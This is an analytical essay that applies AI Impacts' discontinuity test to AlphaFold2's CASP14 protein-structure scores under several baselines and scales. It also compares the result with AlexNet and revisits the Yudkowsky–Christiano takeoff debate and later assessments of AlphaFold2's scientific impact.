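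AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is worth at least 10 years of progress and large if it is worth at least 100. One of its definitions doesn't subtract the time that passed during the jump. For a contest held every two years, this changes the classification only of gains worth between 10 and 12 years.

The project looked at 38 trends in areas such as ship size, explosives and chess programs, and found at least one discontinuity of ten years or more in 20 of them. It had picked trends that looked likely to contain one, so discontinuities should be rarer in general. It did not cover protein structure prediction, but the test is easy to apply to the CASP scores.

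The test uses past rates of progress, which excludes baselines based on the other groups' progress from 2018 to 2020. On the ordinary GDT_TS scale, AlphaFold2's lead equals at most one year of progress at the 2016–18 rate, 3.4 years at the 2012–16 rate and 15 years at the average rate since 1994. It passes the test only if the baseline includes many years of slow progress.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a rule for when to switch from an old, slow trend to a new, faster one. After one unusually large gain, the rule still uses the old trend to measure the next. Two in a row count as evidence that progress has sped up, so the rule measures the third against the new trend. The size of AlphaFold2's jump under this rule therefore depends on whether it was the second large gain in a row or the third.

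The economists Hill and Stein (2026) write in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that winning scores rarely exceeded 40 up to 2016 and then made a "discrete shift" in 2018. By this account, AlphaFold2 was the second large gain, and the old trend still applies. AI Impacts calculates a trend's rate from its first and last points, so the old rate includes the 2018 score. If the winning score rose from 40 in 2006 to 58.9 in 2018, the rate was 1.6 points a year, and AlphaFold2's gain of 28.1 points is a discontinuity of 16 years. If the 2006 score was 30, the discontinuity is 9.7 years, just below the threshold.

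AlQuraishi, however, describes the gain from 2014 to 2016 as about equal to the first AlphaFold's. That makes AlphaFold2 the third large gain in a row, so the 2016–18 rate applies and the discontinuity is only one year. His account seems the better guide, because he looked at the size of each round's gain and contact prediction accuracy also rose sharply in 2016.

AI Impacts also asks whether a discontinuity is "robust", meaning that the new point clearly departs from an established trend. A point that misses the trend line is not very surprising when the earlier data are sparse or do not fit any curve well. The CASP scores had been flat for about a decade and then rose quickly for two or three rounds, and each round's score had a standard error of several points. There was no single obvious way to extend them to 2020, so even a 16-year discontinuity would be hard to call robust.

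### A comparison with AlexNet

Many people treat AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, as the start of modern deep learning. AlQuraishi considered AlexNet incremental compared with AlphaFold2, which he likened to reaching 2020's accuracy on ImageNet in 2012. Taken literally, that would put AlphaFold2 eight years ahead of schedule, still short of ten years.

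AI Impacts tested AlexNet on three scales, the error rate, its logarithm and its inverse, and found no discontinuity of ten years on any of them. The same three scales can be applied to the best team's FM medians by treating the distance from 100 as the error. That error was about 60 in 2016, 41.1 in 2018 and 13 in 2020. On the inverse scale, the calculation is:

2 × (1/13 − 1/41.1) / (1/41.1 − 1/60) = 13.7 years of progress

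| Scale | Years of progress at the 2016–18 rate | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining error | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Logarithm of remaining error | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| Inverse of remaining error | 13.7 | 11.7 |

AlphaFold2 passes the test for a discontinuity on the inverse scale even against the fast recent trend, which AlexNet did not. But small differences between high scores have a large effect on this scale. If AlphaFold2's median had been 85 instead of 87, the discontinuity would have been 9.0 years. A fall in error from 20 points to 10 also counts as five times as much progress as a fall from 100 to 50, which is hard to justify when some of the last ten points reflect errors in the experiments.

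An exponential curve, by contrast, shows no discontinuity. AI Impacts tends to favour exponential trends when the shape is unclear. The best median score grew by 47% from 2016 to 2018, and another 47% would have brought it to 86.7 in 2020, almost exactly AlphaFold2's 87.0. But the same curve would have reached 128 in 2022, so it cannot be the right shape for a score that stops at 100.

### Two years between measurements

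CASP measures progress only every two years, so it cannot show how sudden the improvement was. A program that gained 1.2 points every month from late 2018 to late 2020 would have produced the same two scores as one that did not improve for 23 months and then gained 28 points in the final month.

Secrecy made the results look more sudden to outsiders. The blogger couteiral, who reviewed the AlphaFold2 paper, recalled in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* (2026) that groups held back their advances until the next assessment because each wanted to come out first. Progress therefore appeared "one CASP at a time". In 2018 Jinbo Xu published his method for predicting distances only a few weeks before the CASP13 results. DeepMind was even more secretive. When John Jumper interviewed for a job there, nobody would admit that the group worked on protein structure prediction.

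The calculation subtracts the years that passed, so the long interval does not by itself create a lead over the trend. If the field had made two years of normal progress and revealed it all on one day, the discontinuity would be zero.

The time between contests can, however, affect whether a lead passes the ten-year test. Suppose CASP had been held every year and DeepMind had improved steadily, gaining 14 points in 2019 and 14 in 2020. At the average rate since 1994, 1.62 points a year, each gain would be worth 8.7 years of progress, or a discontinuity of 7.7 years after subtracting the year it took. Neither gain would pass, but the same 28 points measured in one two-year step give a discontinuity of 15 years, which does. A test for large single-step gains will find more of them when the steps are further apart.

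### AlphaFold2 in the takeoff debate

In September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both study the risks of advanced AI, argued over AlphaFold2 in an online debate about "takeoff", the speed at which AI might go from modest effects to transforming the world (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano had argued in a 2018 essay that change would be fairly continuous, because a slightly worse system usually comes before a very powerful one and has nearly as much effect. Yudkowsky thought this was often false and cited AlphaFold2 as one example.

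Yudkowsky argued that AlphaFold2 shocked specialists even though the first AlphaFold had already shocked them, and that nobody else had built a system 90% as good before it. In his view, its parts had precedents across AI research, but only DeepMind knew how to combine them. He accepted that the first AlphaFold "presaged" the second, but said that one can always find such a predecessor, and that only AlphaFold2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's structure.

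The CASP14 scores support his claim about a system 90% as good. On the 38 hardest units, the best first models from all other groups averaged 79% of AlphaFold2's GDT_TS. Over a wider set of targets, the runner-up had 81% of AlphaFold2's average TM-score. These scores show a large lead over competitors in 2020, but not a break with the past, because a group can widen its lead while staying close to its own earlier trend.

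Christiano replied that he did not know what AlphaFold2 was good for or how many people had been working on the problem, and he guessed that its value was fairly small. He would be surprised if research produced something worth far more than the investment in it, but not if a modest effort produced a large technical gain in a small field. He expected big gains when a large laboratory takes over a problem from a single programmer, as he thought had happened with the board game Go, or when a new competitor improves faster than the rest. He also objected that Yudkowsky could not claim events had proved him right unless he had said in advance what he expected.

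The arrival of a large laboratory explains the 2018 gain better than the 2020 gain. AlQuraishi thought that about half of the first AlphaFold's improvement came from simple ideas and half from sophisticated engineering, which a well-funded newcomer could supply. By 2020 DeepMind was no longer new, and its rivals had had two years to study its method, yet its second gain in points was larger than its first. Christiano's other explanation, that one competitor keeps improving faster than the rest, still fits, but it nearly restates the result unless one can predict which competitor that will be.

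People who doubt that AlphaFold2 supports Yudkowsky can also point to the Metaculus forecasts and to the faster progress after 2012. The forecasts are weak evidence because they show confidence that a breakthrough would come by 2031, not that it would come in 2020. The faster progress is a stronger objection because it removes most of the discontinuity measured against the pace of the 2000s. But AlphaFold2 was still three or four years ahead of the pace the best groups had set before DeepMind entered.

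Yudkowsky and Christiano were partly talking about different quantities. GDT_TS can rise steadily while usefulness rises suddenly, if models become useful only above a certain accuracy. Something like this happened with the bacterial membrane protein T1058, where more than 30 server models had failed to solve the crystal structure before AlphaFold2's model succeeded. For other proteins, less accurate models were already good enough, so no single threshold applies to the whole field.

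### Assessments from 2026

Hill and Stein found that the number of experimental structures barely changed after July 2021, when DeepMind released AlphaFold2 and its first large set of predictions. Yudkowsky had expected AlphaFold2 to start replacing experiments, but laboratories used the predictions as starting points for solving structures. Basic research also shifted towards less-studied proteins, rising by 15 to 40% for proteins with no earlier structure relative to those that already had one. Early-stage drug research showed no such shift. Christiano's guess that the value would be small therefore looks too low for basic science, but the effect on medicine remains unclear.

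Hill and Stein call AlphaFold2 a "massive technology shock" and say the scientific community did not expect it. This matters for their method, which compares research before and after the release and works best if scientists had not already adjusted. Their evidence, mostly news reports and conference attendees who described themselves as "in shock", shows that people were surprised but not how many years early the result came. The release itself was not a complete surprise, since DeepMind had announced its CASP14 scores more than seven months before.

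For scientists who use protein structures, the change was much more abrupt than the rise in CASP scores. DeepMind's first release contained about 365,000 predicted structures. Laboratories deposited 15,436 experimental structures in the public database in 2020, according to an essay on Metaculus, so the release equalled about 24 years of deposits at that rate. If the database had kept growing by 10% a year from its 170,000 structures, it would have taken about 12 years to add as many. By either estimate, the increase in available structures passes the ten-year test. Both estimates count a predicted structure as equal to an experimental one, however, and some of the proteins already had experimental structures.

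The essay by couteiral puts more weight on earlier work, tracing AlphaFold2 to a decade of slow progress in predicting contacts from related sequences. Researchers had proposed this approach in 1994, but the field adopted deep learning late. AlQuraishi likewise names a 2016 paper by Xu's group as the first real demonstration of what deep learning could do for structure prediction. AlphaFold2 thus arrived soon after the field began using methods that had transformed image recognition several years before.

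The same essay says that the first AlphaFold improved template-free prediction more in one round than the field had in a decade. AlQuraishi's figures do not support this for the decade just before AlphaFold, since they imply that the two rounds from 2012 to 2016 together gained slightly more than AlphaFold did. The comparison holds better for the flat decade before 2012.

The long preparation helps explain why a large gain was possible by 2020, but it does not explain DeepMind's lead, because the other groups could use the same earlier work and still scored 18 points lower on hard targets. Despite the emphasis on that work, couteiral calls AlphaFold2 the greatest scientific advance he has ever witnessed.
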